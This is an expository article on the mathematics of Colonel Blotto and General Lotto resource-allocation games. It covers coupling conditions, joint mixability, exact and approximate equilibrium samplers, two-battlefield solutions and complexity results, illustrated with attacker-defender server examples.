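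The defender can reduce b by increasing its budget. Doubling the budget cuts b from 0.6 to 0.3 and the attacker's expected share from 0.3 to 0.15. Doubling it again reduces the share by only another 0.075 and takes twice as much additional budget as the first doubling. The attacker's returns do not diminish while it remains the weaker player, because each additional unit of budget adds the same amount to its expected share.

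These results assume that both players can spread resources over any number of battlefields. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) studies a General Lotto game in which one player, such as an attacker with a single team, can bid on only one battlefield at a time. In an example with three battlefields worth a half, a third and a sixth of the total, a restricted player with half of its opponent's budget has a guaranteed share between 0.200 and 0.204, compared with 0.25 without the restriction. With equal budgets, it gets 0.3 instead of 0.5.

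The restricted player also chooses its targets differently. In the strategy that guarantees 0.200, it never attacks the least valuable battlefield, and it attacks the second most valuable 60% of the time and the most valuable 40% of the time. These probabilities are inversely proportional to value, so the opponent has the same expected value at risk on both and cannot gain by guarding one more closely than the other. The spread of value now affects the payoff too. If all three battlefields were worth a third, the restricted player could guarantee itself 0.222 by choosing one at random and bidding uniformly from 0 to 1 there.

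### The remaining gap

The General Lotto bids meet each player's budget only on average. If the defender drew its ten bids independently, their total would typically be about 0.2 above or below its budget. The attacker's total would typically be about 0.24 above or below its budget of 0.6.

The bids also solve the Blotto game if both players have a feasible coupling for them, but a single valuable battlefield can make that impossible. If three battlefields are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the weaker player has a budget of 0.8, that player's bids on the first battlefield would have to range up to 1, which is more than the whole budget.

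## When can those amounts be made to fit a fixed budget?

The General Lotto bids also solve the Blotto game, as long as no battlefield is worth too much. With budgets of 1 and b and common values that sum to 1, the largest value must satisfy

max v_i ≤ b/2.

Vianney Perchet, Philippe Rigollet and Thibaut Le Gouic proved this coupling condition in *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings*. When it holds, each player can couple its General Lotto bids so that every allocation stays within the budget, and any pair of such couplings, one for each player, forms a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the weaker player has no such coupling and needs different bids.

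The payoffs carry over as well: b/2 for the weaker player and 1 − b/2 for the stronger one.

If all n battlefields have equal value, the condition becomes b ≥ 2/n, which is the range where Roberson's simplest formulas apply. The network with one crucial server also meets the condition, because the server is worth 0.28 and half of the attacker's budget of 0.6 is 0.3. If the defender doubled its budget, b would fall to 0.3 and the game would no longer meet the condition. The attacker's share of 0.15 in that case, calculated earlier for the General Lotto game, is only an upper limit in the Blotto game.

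The condition is easier to meet when the value is spread over many battlefields. In the 2008 US presidential election, California had 55 of the 538 electoral votes, more than any other state. If each state is a battlefield worth its electoral votes, the condition holds whenever the poorer campaign has at least about a fifth of the richer one's budget. With only two battlefields, one of them is worth at least half the total, so the condition holds only if both the budgets and the values are equal.

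### Why a larger value makes the bids impossible

The weaker player's bids on battlefield i run up to 2v_i, so 2v_i must not exceed that player's budget. For example, if a battlefield is worth 0.3 and the budget is 0.5, the bids run up to 0.6, and one bid in twelve would exceed the whole budget however the bids are coupled across battlefields.

The stronger player's bids have the same range, but its budget is 1, so it only needs every value to be at most 1/2. If the largest value lies between b/2 and 1/2, only the stronger player can carry out its General Lotto plan.

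### A worked example with six battlefields

Suppose six battlefields are worth 0.25, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and the weaker player has a budget of b = 0.5. The largest value is exactly b/2, so the game only just meets the condition.

The first two battlefields are worth 0.5 in total, and so are the other four. The stronger player draws a number T uniformly from 0 to 1. It bids 2v_iT on each of the first two battlefields and 2v_i(1 − T) on each of the other four.

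The weaker player picks one of these two halves at random and bids nothing on the other. It then splits the chosen half into two parts worth 0.25 each. In the first half, each part is a single battlefield. In the second half, the third and fourth battlefields form one part and the fifth and sixth form the other. The player draws S uniformly from 0 to 1, bids 2v_iS on each battlefield i in one part, and bids 2v_i(1 − S) on each battlefield i in the other.

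If T is 0.6, S is 0.7 and the weaker player picks the second half, the bids are as follows.

| Battlefield | Value | Stronger player's bid | Weaker player's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | stronger |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | stronger |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.21 | weaker |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | weaker |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | stronger |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | stronger |
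| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | |

Both players spend exactly their budgets in every draw. The stronger player's bids on the first two battlefields add up to 2 × 0.5 × T = T, and its other bids add up to 1 − T. The weaker player's two parts receive 0.5S and 0.5(1 − S), which add up to 0.5.

The marginals are also correct. T and 1 − T are both uniform from 0 to 1, so each of the stronger player's bids is uniform from 0 to 2v_i. On each battlefield, the weaker player bids zero with probability 0.5, which equals 1 − b, and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range.

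The weaker player therefore earns b/2, or 0.25, on average, and the stronger player earns 0.75. In a single play, the weaker player wins nothing with probability 1/4, 0.25 with probability 1/2 and 0.5 with probability 1/4.

If the stronger player always bid each battlefield's exact value, the weaker player could bid 0.26 on a battlefield worth 0.25 and 0.21 on one worth 0.20, and win 0.45 of the total value every time.

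The random strategy works only if the opponent cannot see any of the bids before committing. An attacker who saw a bid of 0.30 on the first battlefield could deduce that T was 0.6, calculate every other bid, and win the last four battlefields, half of the overall value, by bidding just over 0.40 in total.

### Why the condition is enough

The example is easy because the values divide neatly into halves and quarters. For other values, Perchet and colleagues used a branch of probability that studies when random quantities can cancel out.

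A set of distributions is jointly mixable if random variables with those distributions can be coupled so that their sum is constant. A feasible coupling of General Lotto bids must spend exactly the budget in every draw, so it exists only if the bid distributions are jointly mixable. *Joint Mixability* (Wang and Wang, 2015) developed the theory mainly for risk management. A bank may know the distribution of each of its losses without knowing how they move together, and a constant total is the extreme case in which the losses offset one another completely.

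Many bid distributions cannot be made to fit a fixed budget. If three bids are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, their average total is 1.5, but the actual total is always a whole number, so it must vary. Three bids that are each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 can be made to total 3 every time by choosing at random among the allocations (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Perchet and colleagues show that whole-number bids spread evenly from zero upwards must meet the requirement for continuous bids, and that their highest possible values must also add up to an even number.

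Wang and Wang begin with a requirement that every jointly mixable set must meet. For bids that start at zero, let ℓ_i be the highest possible bid on battlefield i and let M be the average total. Then

max ℓ_i ≤ M ≤ (sum of all ℓ_i) − max ℓ_i.

The left side holds because the highest bid must fit within the constant total. The right side holds because the other bids must be able to reach M when the bid with the widest range is zero.

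For the weaker player's General Lotto bids, the left side is 2 × max v_i ≤ b, which is the coupling condition again. The right side then follows. Each bid averages at most half of its highest amount, so the highest amounts add up to at least 2M. Removing the largest, which is at most M, leaves at least M.

The harder step is to show that any bids which meet this requirement can be drawn jointly so that they always add up to the budget. For uniform bids, Wang and Wang start with three that range from 0 to ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_3, where ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 = ℓ_3. If U is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, then ℓ_1U, ℓ_2U and ℓ_3(1 − U) are uniform on those ranges and always add up to ℓ_3.

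If no range is the sum of the other two, they cut the uniform distributions into shorter ones and arrange the pieces in six groups of three, where one range in each group is the sum of the other two. They then choose among the six groups with probabilities that restore the original distributions. If there are more than three bids, they merge the two with the shortest ranges into one bid with their combined range, and repeat until three remain.

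This settles the question for the stronger player, whose bids are all uniform. The weaker player's bids are harder to handle because each is zero with probability 1 − b. Wang and Wang also prove that the requirement is sufficient for any distributions in which larger amounts are never more likely than smaller ones, which had been conjectured for about four years. Their theorem does not directly allow a positive probability of exactly zero, so Perchet and colleagues spread that probability over a narrow range just above zero, keeping the average bid the same, and then apply the theorem. As the range shrinks to nothing, the resulting couplings approach a coupling of the original bids.

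This proves that a coupling exists but gives no way to sample from it. Wang and Wang remark that an explicit formula for such couplings seems very difficult to write down.

### What earlier solutions assumed

Before this result, the known solutions for three or more battlefields of unequal value applied only when the budgets were equal or many battlefields had the same value.

When budgets are equal, b is 1, and the coupling condition requires only that no battlefield be worth more than all the others together. Gross's 1950 construction covers this case by sorting the battlefields into three groups and using the groups as the sides of a triangle. Perchet and colleagues list Jean-François Laslier's *How Two-Party Competition Treats Minorities* (2002) as another complete solution for equal budgets and unequal values.

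In a 2018 paper, Thomas extended a geometric construction by Laslier and Picard. Each battlefield becomes one side of a polygon, with a length proportional to the battlefield's value, and the polygon must contain a circle that touches every side. The player picks a random point in the circle and divides the budget in proportion to the areas of the triangles that the point forms with the sides, as in Gross and Wagner's method for three battlefields.

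A suitable polygon does not always exist, because no side can be longer than its two neighbours combined. Battlefields with values in proportion to 1, 2, 3, 109, 110, 111 and 325 cannot form one, since 325 is more than the sum of the next two largest values, 110 and 111. A coupling still exists, because 325 is less than half the total of 661. Gross's method finds one, for example by grouping the battlefields into totals of 325, 221 and 115.

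These constructions still work for the stronger player when the budgets are unequal. The stronger player's General Lotto bids are uniform from 0 to 2v_i whatever the weaker player's budget, so the stronger player can use Gross's strategy unchanged, and the weaker player can never expect more than b/2 against it. The constructions do not provide a strategy for the weaker player, who has to leave some battlefields empty.

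*The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* (Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, 2014) shows how to make the amounts fit the budget when there are enough battlefields of each value. If n_i battlefields share a value, 2/n_i must be less than b. At b = 0.6, this requires at least four battlefields of every value, and even with equal budgets it requires at least three. Both players give each group of equally valued battlefields a fixed share of their budget, in proportion to the group's total value, and use Roberson's strategy within the group. An opponent who knows how much each group receives gains nothing, because the bids on individual battlefields still have the right marginal distributions.

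Any game that meets this requirement also meets the coupling condition, because n_i equal battlefields are worth at most 1 in total, so each is worth at most 1/n_i, which is less than b/2. The converse fails for the network with one crucial server, which meets the coupling condition but has only one server of the highest value, so this method cannot solve it at any budget. Schwartz and colleagues considered the excluded cases to be of limited practical interest. That seems too dismissive for security, where a defender may well have a single target that matters more than the rest.

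| Result for three or more battlefields | Budgets | Common values |
|---|---|---|
| Gross, 1950 | equal | any |
| Laslier, 2002 | equal | any |
| Roberson, 2006 | any | all equal |
| Schwartz and colleagues, 2014 | equal or unequal | more than 2/b battlefields of each value |
| Thomas, 2018 | equal | sides of a suitable polygon |
| Perchet and colleagues, 2022 | equal or unequal | none above b/2 |

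### Drawing an allocation

To use a coupling, a player needs a procedure that produces one complete allocation at a time. Perchet and colleagues reduced the problem to coupling at most four random quantities, however many battlefields there are. Bichler and Ghosh kept this idea and simplified the steps. The attacker in the server example illustrates their version. It has a budget of 0.6 and contests each server with probability 0.6, bidding up to 0.56 on the crucial server and up to 0.16 on each of the nine minor ones.

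The attacker first decides which servers to contest. It takes two servers at a time, raising the probability of contesting one and lowering the other until one of them reaches 0 or 1. For two minor servers that both start at 0.6, the new probabilities are 1 and 0.2. The attacker chooses at random which server gets which, so each still has a probability of 0.6 on average. If it decided on each server independently, it would sometimes contest too many or too few for the bids to add up to its budget of 0.6.

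It continues with the next undecided pair. After all nine minor servers, it has definitely chosen five, definitely dropped three, and has one left with a probability of 0.4. It then trades this last one off against the crucial server. Bids on the crucial server have 3.5 times the range, so a small change in its probability offsets a large change in the minor server's. There are two possible results:

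- With probability 0.6, the attacker drops the minor server, and its probability of contesting the crucial server rises to 5/7.
- With probability 0.4, it contests the minor server for certain, and its probability of contesting the crucial server falls to 3/7.

The crucial server's probability, averaged over the two, is still 0.6. At most one server is left undecided, and the expected total of the bids is 0.6 in every case.

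Suppose the attacker has dropped the last minor server and is certain to contest the other five. The attacker merges the bids on these five into groups, adding servers to a group as long as their combined range is at most 0.6. The first three have a combined range of 0.48, and a fourth would bring it to 0.64, so the other two form a second group with a range of 0.32. The attacker needs only one random number per group, which it divides among that group's servers in proportion to their ranges. The stronger player in the six-battlefield example used a single T for several bids in the same way.

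There are never more than three groups. A new group starts only when the next bid does not fit, so any two neighbouring groups have a combined range greater than the budget. Four groups would therefore have a combined range of more than twice the budget. This is impossible because uniform bids average half their range and the average total equals the budget, so the ranges cannot add up to more than that.

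The attacker must now couple three quantities so that they always add up to 0.6: the total for the pair of servers, uniform from 0 to 0.32; the total for the group of three, uniform from 0 to 0.48; and the bid on the crucial server, which is zero with probability 2/7 and otherwise uniform from 0 to 0.56.

Bichler and Ghosh treat each possible combination of amounts as a point and join certain points with straight lines. If the amounts at each end of a line add up to 0.6, so do the amounts at every point on it. They give formulas for at most seven lines and for the probability of choosing each. The attacker picks a line with these probabilities and then a random point on it, which produces the required distributions.

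About 40% of the time, the attacker uses the line from (0.32, 0.28, 0) to (0, 0.04, 0.56), where the three numbers are the total bids on the pair of servers, the group of three, and the crucial server. Three quarters of the way along this line, at (0.08, 0.10, 0.42), the attacker bids 0.04 on each server in the pair, about 0.033 on each server in the group of three, 0.42 on the crucial server, and nothing on the other four. With probability 2/7, the attacker uses the line from (0.32, 0.28, 0) to (0.12, 0.48, 0), where the bid on the crucial server is always zero.

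Weinstein (2012), in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, had already found a one-dimensional coupling for a simpler case, with equal budgets and three equal battlefields. Earlier strategies for that case had spread the allocations over a two-dimensional area.

The defender's draw is simpler because the defender never abandons a server. They can group the crucial server with two minor ones, put six more minor servers in a second group, and leave the last one on its own. The amounts for these three groups have ranges of 0.88, 0.96 and 0.16, and the same formulas couple the amounts so that they total 1.

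In other games, three groups and an undecided battlefield may remain, which makes four quantities. Bichler and Ghosh usually split them into two pairs and add a temporary random number to each pair as a third member. One pair gets Z, which is uniform between 0 and some amount d, and the other gets d − Z. They couple each set of three so that its total is constant. The temporary numbers always add up to d, so removing them leaves four bids with a constant total.

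This can fail when the undecided bid is usually zero but sometimes very large. When this happens, the procedure first determines whether that bid is zero, then couples the other three bids differently in each case so that their distributions are uniform when averaged over the two cases.

### From an approximate sampler to an exact one

Perchet and colleagues also handled the last four quantities, but only approximately. They rounded the bids to a fine grid and set up a table with a cell for each combination of three bids. The budget determines the fourth, apart from a small correction for rounding. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with equal weight in every cell, rescales the weights to match the required distribution of each bid in turn, and repeats until all four distributions are nearly right. A final adjustment makes every allocation fit the budget exactly.

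The result is an ε-equilibrium, and computing it takes a number of steps that grows like

n² + log(1/ε)/ε⁴.

The budgets and values do not affect this bound, but halving the error takes about sixteen times as much computation. The grid must be twice as fine in three dimensions, which gives eight times as many cells, and the number of rounds of rescaling roughly doubles.

Bichler and Ghosh's sampler, published in November 2026, uses straight-line formulas to produce an exact equilibrium without a grid or table. The time to draw an allocation grows in proportion to n, and no method can improve on that growth rate because just writing down n bids takes that long.

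The exact result assumes a computer that can handle real numbers with unlimited precision. An ordinary computer can't always sample an exact equilibrium, because it can produce only finitely many different bids in a limited time. With three equal battlefields and equal budgets, for example, every equilibrium requires a continuous range of bids.

Bichler and Ghosh therefore also give a version for ordinary computers, which replaces the continuous random numbers with fractions from a very fine grid. Every draw still uses exactly the full budget, because the formulas work for any value of the random numbers. The strategies again form an ε-equilibrium, but the computation grows with the number of binary digits of accuracy instead of with 1/ε⁴. For an error of one millionth of the total value, the number of binary digits is 20, while 1/ε⁴ is 10²⁴.

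Most defenders do not need that precision, because their estimates of what each target is worth are probably off by much more than a millionth, or even a hundredth, of the total. For them, the newer method's main advantage is that it is simpler to run and has no accuracy settings to choose.

Both methods also work for some games with player-specific values. The players can couple a General Lotto solution whenever none of its bid ranges exceeds the weaker player's budget. Bichler and Ghosh's algorithm can find such a solution, or show that none exists, in time that grows like n log n.

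Perchet and colleagues offer a simpler test for players who disagree only slightly. They measure the disagreement by a number r, roughly the typical relative difference between the two players' values. The players can couple their bids if the weaker player values no battlefield at more than (1 − r)b/2. A typical difference of about 20% lowers this limit from 0.5b to about 0.4b. The test is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary, and Perchet and colleagues left open how much it could be relaxed.

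## What happens when one battlefield is worth too much or one budget is too small?

When one battlefield is worth more than b/2, the weaker player cannot use the General Lotto bids, because some of them would exceed its budget. It has to bid differently and usually earns less than b/2.

The weaker player can never bid more than b, but the stronger player's General Lotto bids on the valuable battlefield are sometimes higher than b, which wastes resources. The stronger player can cut those bids to just over b and use the savings on other battlefields.

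### Two sites worth 0.7 and 0.3

The loss is easiest to see with two battlefields, where the coupling condition fails unless both the values and the budgets are equal. Suppose an operator with a budget of 1 guards two sites worth 0.7 and 0.3 against an attacker with a budget of 0.6. In the General Lotto game, both sides would sometimes bid almost 1.4 on the more valuable site, and the attacker would win 0.30 of the total value on average, compared with 0.21 in the Blotto game.

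The operator would need 1.2 to match the attacker's full budget at both sites, so it can secure only one of them at a time. The attacker's payoff then depends on which site each side chooses:

| | Operator secures the richer site | Operator secures the poorer site |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the richer site | 0 | 0.7 |
| Attack on the poorer site | 0.3 | 0 |

The operator should secure the richer site with probability 0.7. An attack there then succeeds 30% of the time and earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. An attack on the poorer site succeeds 70% of the time and also earns 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average.

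The attacker should attack the richer site with probability only 0.3, even though it is worth more than twice as much as the other. The operator then loses 0.21 on average, whichever site it secures. If the attacker chose the richer site half the time, the operator could secure it every time and lose only 0.15 on average.

The attacker cannot do better by splitting its budget. The operator can bid 0.7 on the site it secures and 0.3 on the other, so the attacker needs more than 0.3 to win the unsecured site. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker cannot bid more than 0.3 at both sites, so it still has to guess which one is unsecured.

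### The full solution for two battlefields

Gross and Wagner solved the game for two battlefields with any budgets and values. Let the battlefields have values v_1 ≥ v_2, and let the stronger player have budget 1 and the weaker player budget b, so the stronger player's lead is d = 1 − b. If the weaker player bids y on battlefield 1 and b − y on battlefield 2, the stronger player wins both by bidding between y and y + d on battlefield 1 and the rest on battlefield 2. Otherwise, ties aside, each player wins one battlefield.

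The stronger player is therefore trying to land in an interval of length d whose position it does not know. It chooses among bids spaced d apart, so that nearly every such interval contains exactly one of them. The number of bids it needs is m, which is 1/d rounded down to a whole number. Let c = v_2/v_1 and

s = 1 + c + c² + … + c^(m−1).

When b is at least 1/2 but less than 1, the equilibrium strategies are:

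- The stronger player bids p, p + d, …, or p + (m−1)d on the richer battlefield, with probabilities c^(m−1)/s, …, c/s, 1/s. The starting point p can be any amount between 1 − md and d.
- The weaker player bids 0, q, 2q, …, or b on the richer battlefield, where q = b/(m−1), with probabilities 1/s, c/s, …, c^(m−1)/s.

Both players put the rest of their budgets on the other battlefield. The weaker player's share is v_1(1 − 1/s).

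If the attacker's budget rises to 0.68, for example, the lead is 0.32 and m is 3. With p = 0.2, the operator bids 0.20, 0.52 or 0.84 on the richer site, with probabilities of about 0.11, 0.27 and 0.62. The attacker bids 0, 0.34 or 0.68 there, with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11. Each of the operator's allocations completely stops one of the attacker's.

The probabilities change by a factor of c at each step to keep the weaker player indifferent. When the weaker player raises its bid on the richer battlefield past one more of the stronger player's possible bids, it gains v_1 against that bid but loses v_2 against the next one up, because it has less left for the poorer battlefield. The next bid up is 1/c times as likely, so the gain and loss cancel.

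The weaker player's share rises in steps, as it does in Roberson's solution for very small budgets. In the table, each range includes its lower end.

| Weaker player's budget b | Share with values 0.7 and 0.3 | Share with equal values |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 0.266 | 0.333 |
| 3/4 to 4/5 | 0.286 | 0.375 |
| 4/5 to 5/6 | 0.294 | 0.400 |
| just below 1 | almost 0.300 | almost 0.500 |
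| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

An operator facing an attacker with b = 0.6 therefore gains nothing from a small increase in its own budget. The attacker's share stays at 0.21 until the operator has more than twice the attacker's budget. The operator can then secure both sites, and the attacker's share drops to zero.

When the values are equal, the weaker player gets b/2 at the lower end of each range, even though the General Lotto bids are still impossible there. With values of 0.7 and 0.3, the weaker player gets less than b/2 at every budget from 1/2 to just below 1, and its share jumps from almost 0.3 to 0.5 when the budgets become equal. A stronger player with a tiny lead can guarantee itself 0.7 by putting its whole budget on the richer site. With equal budgets, both players put everything there and tie on both sites.

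Gross and Wagner gave one family of optimal strategies. In *Waging simple wars*, Macdonell and Mastronardi (2015) found every equilibrium of every two-battlefield game and showed that all equilibria of a given game have the same payoffs. They also extended the method to budgets with nonlinear limits.

The blog post *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* explains a graphical method for two sites of equal value. The method plots each player's possible allocations as a diagonal line, then draws a path that bounces between the two lines and forms triangles. The equilibrium allocations lie inside some of these triangles. With budgets of 1 and 0.6, the stronger player always puts at least 0.6 on one site and at least 0.2 on the other, and the weaker player always puts at least 0.4 on one site.

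### Why a fine grid can fail

Games with three or more battlefields of unequal value have no comparable general formula when the coupling condition fails. Efficient algorithms can exactly solve a discrete version of the game, in which the budgets are divided into small units. But Bichler and Ghosh show that the discrete solution can be badly wrong for the continuous game, however small the units are.

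Their example has two battlefields of equal value and budgets of 1 and 2/3. With units of 1/30, the stronger player has 30 units and the weaker player 20. The following strategies form an exact equilibrium of the discrete game:

- The weaker player bids (0, 20), (10, 10) or (20, 0), each with probability 1/3.
- The stronger player bids (9, 21) or (20, 10) with probability 1/3 each, and (11, 19) or (21, 9) with probability 1/6 each.

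The weaker player's share is 1/3, which is also its correct share in the continuous game. But the stronger player's strategy has a weakness that doesn't show up on the grid. To beat the bids of 9 on the first battlefield and 10 on the second, the weaker player needs 10 + 11 = 21 in whole units, one more than it has. In the continuous game, it can bid 9.5 and 10.5, which add up to exactly 20.

With those bids, it wins one battlefield against every allocation except (11, 19). Its share is 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, a gain of 1/12 of the total value. Using smaller units doesn't help, because the same construction works with 300 units or 3 million.

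A player must use a full unit for each narrow win in the discrete game, but not in the continuous game. The discrete game can still have equilibria that work well in the continuous game, but an algorithm that returns an arbitrary equilibrium may not find one. These differences don't matter if the resource comes in whole units, such as patrol teams.

### A guarantee for every budget and set of common values

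For any budgets, any common values and any error ε, Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme computes an ε-equilibrium of the continuous game. Every allocation the players draw stays within budget, and the guarantee holds against all continuous deviations.

The scheme is a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*, which means that its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input and 1/ε. If the computer can handle exact real numbers, the number of operations grows at most like

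n + N²/ε⁵,

where N is the smaller of n and 1/ε, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For ten battlefields, it gives about 3 × 10⁸ at ε = 0.05 and 10¹² at ε = 0.01, although the constants could make the actual counts much larger. Halving the error multiplies the second term by 32, or by 128 when there are more than 1/ε battlefields. Bichler and Ghosh used ChatGPT to help improve these bounds.

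The scheme is mainly useful when the coupling condition fails, because the exact sampler for games that meet the condition is much faster. Once the scheme has computed the strategies, drawing an allocation is quick.

### Quantile bids

The scheme first limits the amounts that each player may bid, without using evenly spaced units. Suppose we knew a nearly optimal strategy. We divide the distribution of its bid on each battlefield into equally likely parts and lower each bid to the smallest amount in its part. These smallest amounts are called *quantiles*.

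For example, suppose an attacker's bid on the crucial server is zero 40% of the time and otherwise uniform from 0 to 0.56. With ten parts, the new bid is zero half the time and otherwise 0.09, 0.19, 0.28, 0.37 or 0.47, each with probability 0.1. No bid goes up, so every allocation still fits the budget. For any given amount, the probability of bidding that much or less rises by at most 0.1, so the opponent's payoff rises by at most a tenth of the total value. With a thousand parts, the payoff rises by at most a thousandth of the total value.

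Rounding to an evenly spaced grid does not have this guarantee, because it limits how far each bid moves but, unlike using quantiles, not how much probability moves. For example, if a player often bids 0.1003, rounding that bid down to 0.1 lets an opponent win all those contests by bidding 0.1001.

The nearly optimal strategy isn't known in advance, so the scheme cannot calculate that strategy's quantiles. But the exact amounts aren't needed, because the payoffs stay the same if the new amounts preserve the order of the bids on each battlefield and whether each combination of bids falls below, at or above each budget. Bichler and Ghosh prove that fractions with denominators below a known limit are always enough to preserve both. The scheme therefore searches for a strategy that uses only those fractions.

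### A finite set of responses

The opponent can still bid any amount, so the scheme reduces the infinitely many possible deviations to a finite set. If a player's possible bids on a battlefield are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, an opposing bid of 0.21 does exactly as well as one of 0.49, because the result depends only on which of the three amounts the opponent ties or beats.

The opponent therefore responds by choosing one of the player's possible bids on each battlefield and either matching or just exceeding it. The response is feasible if the chosen bids add up to no more than the opponent's budget, or to strictly less than the budget if the opponent exceeds any of them.

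This test finds the deviation that the grid missed. A player with a budget of 20 can bid just over 9 on one battlefield and just over 10 on the other, because 9 + 10 = 19 is less than 20. The scheme needs only one allocation for each combination that fits within the budget, and together these allocations include a best response to any strategy that uses the permitted bids.

### Learning within the budget

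The two finite sets are far too large to list, so the scheme finds good strategies by simulating repeated play. It uses *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning method that gives each option a weight and, after every round, raises the weights of options that did well compared with the others.

Keeping a weight for every complete allocation would take too long, so the scheme keeps separate weights for the bids on each battlefield. It uses these weights only as a guide, because there may be no way to combine the resulting marginals into allocations that fit the budget. In each round, it also selects one complete allocation within budget for each side. It then applies penalties where the distribution of the selected bids differs from the guide, which pushes the two distributions closer together over many rounds.

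The player's final strategy is to draw one allocation at random from the list the scheme selected, with every entry equally likely. Every allocation on the list stays within the budget. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the list has about N/ε⁴ entries, or 1.6 million for ten battlefields and ε = 0.05. The scheme stores the list in a compact form.

Choosing an allocation in each round is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the best set of items within a weight limit, with the budget as the limit. The scheme solves it approximately by working through the battlefields one at a time, but it checks the budget exactly.

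### Many minor battlefields and awkward budgets

When a game has thousands of minor battlefields, the scheme replaces them with about 8/ε equal ones before it starts learning. Afterwards, it converts the bids back without exceeding the budget. It arranges the bids on the replacement battlefields in order around a circle and gives each original battlefield an arc proportional to its value. It then rotates the arcs by a random amount, and each original battlefield receives the lowest bid level that its arc touches, scaled by the arc's length. Using the lowest level ensures that the total cannot rise. The conversion reduces the payoff only slightly because every replaced battlefield has a small value.

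The scheme also replaces b with a nearby simpler fraction. But a tiny change in budget can have a large effect. With sites worth 0.7 and 0.3, the weaker player's share jumps from zero to 0.21 when b reaches 1/2. The scheme therefore adjusts the bids for the original budgets so that no new combination of wins within the opponent's budget would raise the opponent's payoff by more than a small amount.

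### Why existence needed its own proof

The scheme computes each player's strategy separately by minimizing the opponent's best payoff. The two strategies form an approximate equilibrium only if these minimized payoffs add up to 1. In the game with two sites they do, because the operator can hold the attacker to 0.21 and the attacker can hold the operator to 0.79. The scheme relies on the sum being 1 in every game.

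In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019) still described the existence of an equilibrium as an open question, even when players agree on what each battlefield is worth. Boix-Adserà and colleagues and Perchet and colleagues later used general theorems on discontinuous games to infer that one exists. Bichler and Ghosh give an example of a game that those theorems do not cover, but it has only two battlefields, and players split ties equally.

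Their own proof avoids ties by adding a small random change to the stronger player's bids, within budget, so that no exact bid has positive probability. As the changes shrink, the player loses nothing. Where two positive bids tied, the changed bid wins about half the time, which is worth the same as splitting the value. Where both bids were zero, the changed bid wins outright. Against such bids, a small change in the weaker player's allocation changes the payoff only slightly, so a classical minimax theorem applies.

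The proof shows that the game has a value, and therefore an ε-equilibrium for every ε above zero. It does not by itself show that an exact equilibrium exists, because a player may have strategies that guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to the value but none that guarantees the value itself.

### An earlier approximation for many battlefields

Vu and colleagues had already proposed a much simpler approximation. A player draws a bid for each battlefield independently from the General Lotto distributions, then multiplies all the bids by the same factor so that they add up to the budget. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 whose bids total 0.84 would reduce a bid of 0.42 on the crucial server to 0.30, and the other bids in the same proportion.

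The rescaling changes the marginals, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium. With many battlefields, the independent draws usually add up to nearly the budget, so the changes are small. Vu and colleagues prove that the error, as a share of the total value, shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of battlefields, so halving it takes about four times as many battlefields. The player cannot reduce the error in a game of a given size. The error bound is also larger when the values or budgets are more unequal.

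Their proof assumes that each battlefield's value, before scaling, stays between a fixed minimum and maximum as the number of battlefields grows. Each battlefield's share of the total then shrinks towards zero, so the coupling condition holds when there are enough battlefields and the players value them alike. The guarantee is strongest where an exact solution is now available, and it doesn't help a defender with one dominant target. But the method is simple and fast, and it works for player-specific values, which Bichler and Ghosh's scheme does not cover. Vu and colleagues extend it to contests where the higher bid is only more likely to win, with an error that also depends on how far the rule departs from winner-takes-all.

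### Richer games that are hard to solve

Bichler and Ghosh's scheme requires two players with common values. Two other papers from 2026 show that some richer games are *PPAD-hard* to solve, even approximately. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which no efficient general algorithm is known. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. An efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would also give an efficient way to find these equilibria.

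*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) studies discrete games with many players who value the battlefields differently. Computing a sufficiently accurate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if each player has only three units of resource, and therefore relatively few possible allocations. If each player has one unit and ties split the value equally, an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium in which each player follows a fixed plan. The case of two units is open. If ties can favour some players over others, the problem is hard even when each player has one unit and all players value the battlefields identically.

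Their proof uses more players as the problem grows, and they asked whether a fixed number would be enough. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, answered that five players are enough when values are player-specific and ties split the value equally. If every tied player receives the full value instead, an efficient algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in fixed plans.

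Pollatos and Kontogiannis also prove that the problem is hard even with two players and two battlefields. Their result covers games in which each player's payoff on a battlefield rises in up to four steps as its own allocation increases, and the two players' payoffs need not add up to a constant. A site that suffers minor damage in a narrow defeat and major damage in a heavy one might have such payoffs. The problem becomes manageable again if the sum of the two players' payoffs has a simple enough mathematical structure, and constant-sum games are the simplest case.

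These hardness results all concern discrete games, and none contradicts the approximation scheme. They also leave open some cases that matter for security, such as a defender facing two attackers with different priorities. That game has three players, and both hardness proofs for multiplayer games require more.

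## Is the equilibrium unique?

A Blotto game can have several equilibria, so two analysts who solve it correctly may give a defender different strategies. The choice between them does not affect the defender's expected payoff if the players agree on what each battlefield is worth. If they don't, the equilibria can have different payoffs, and following one of them no longer protects the defender against every attacker.

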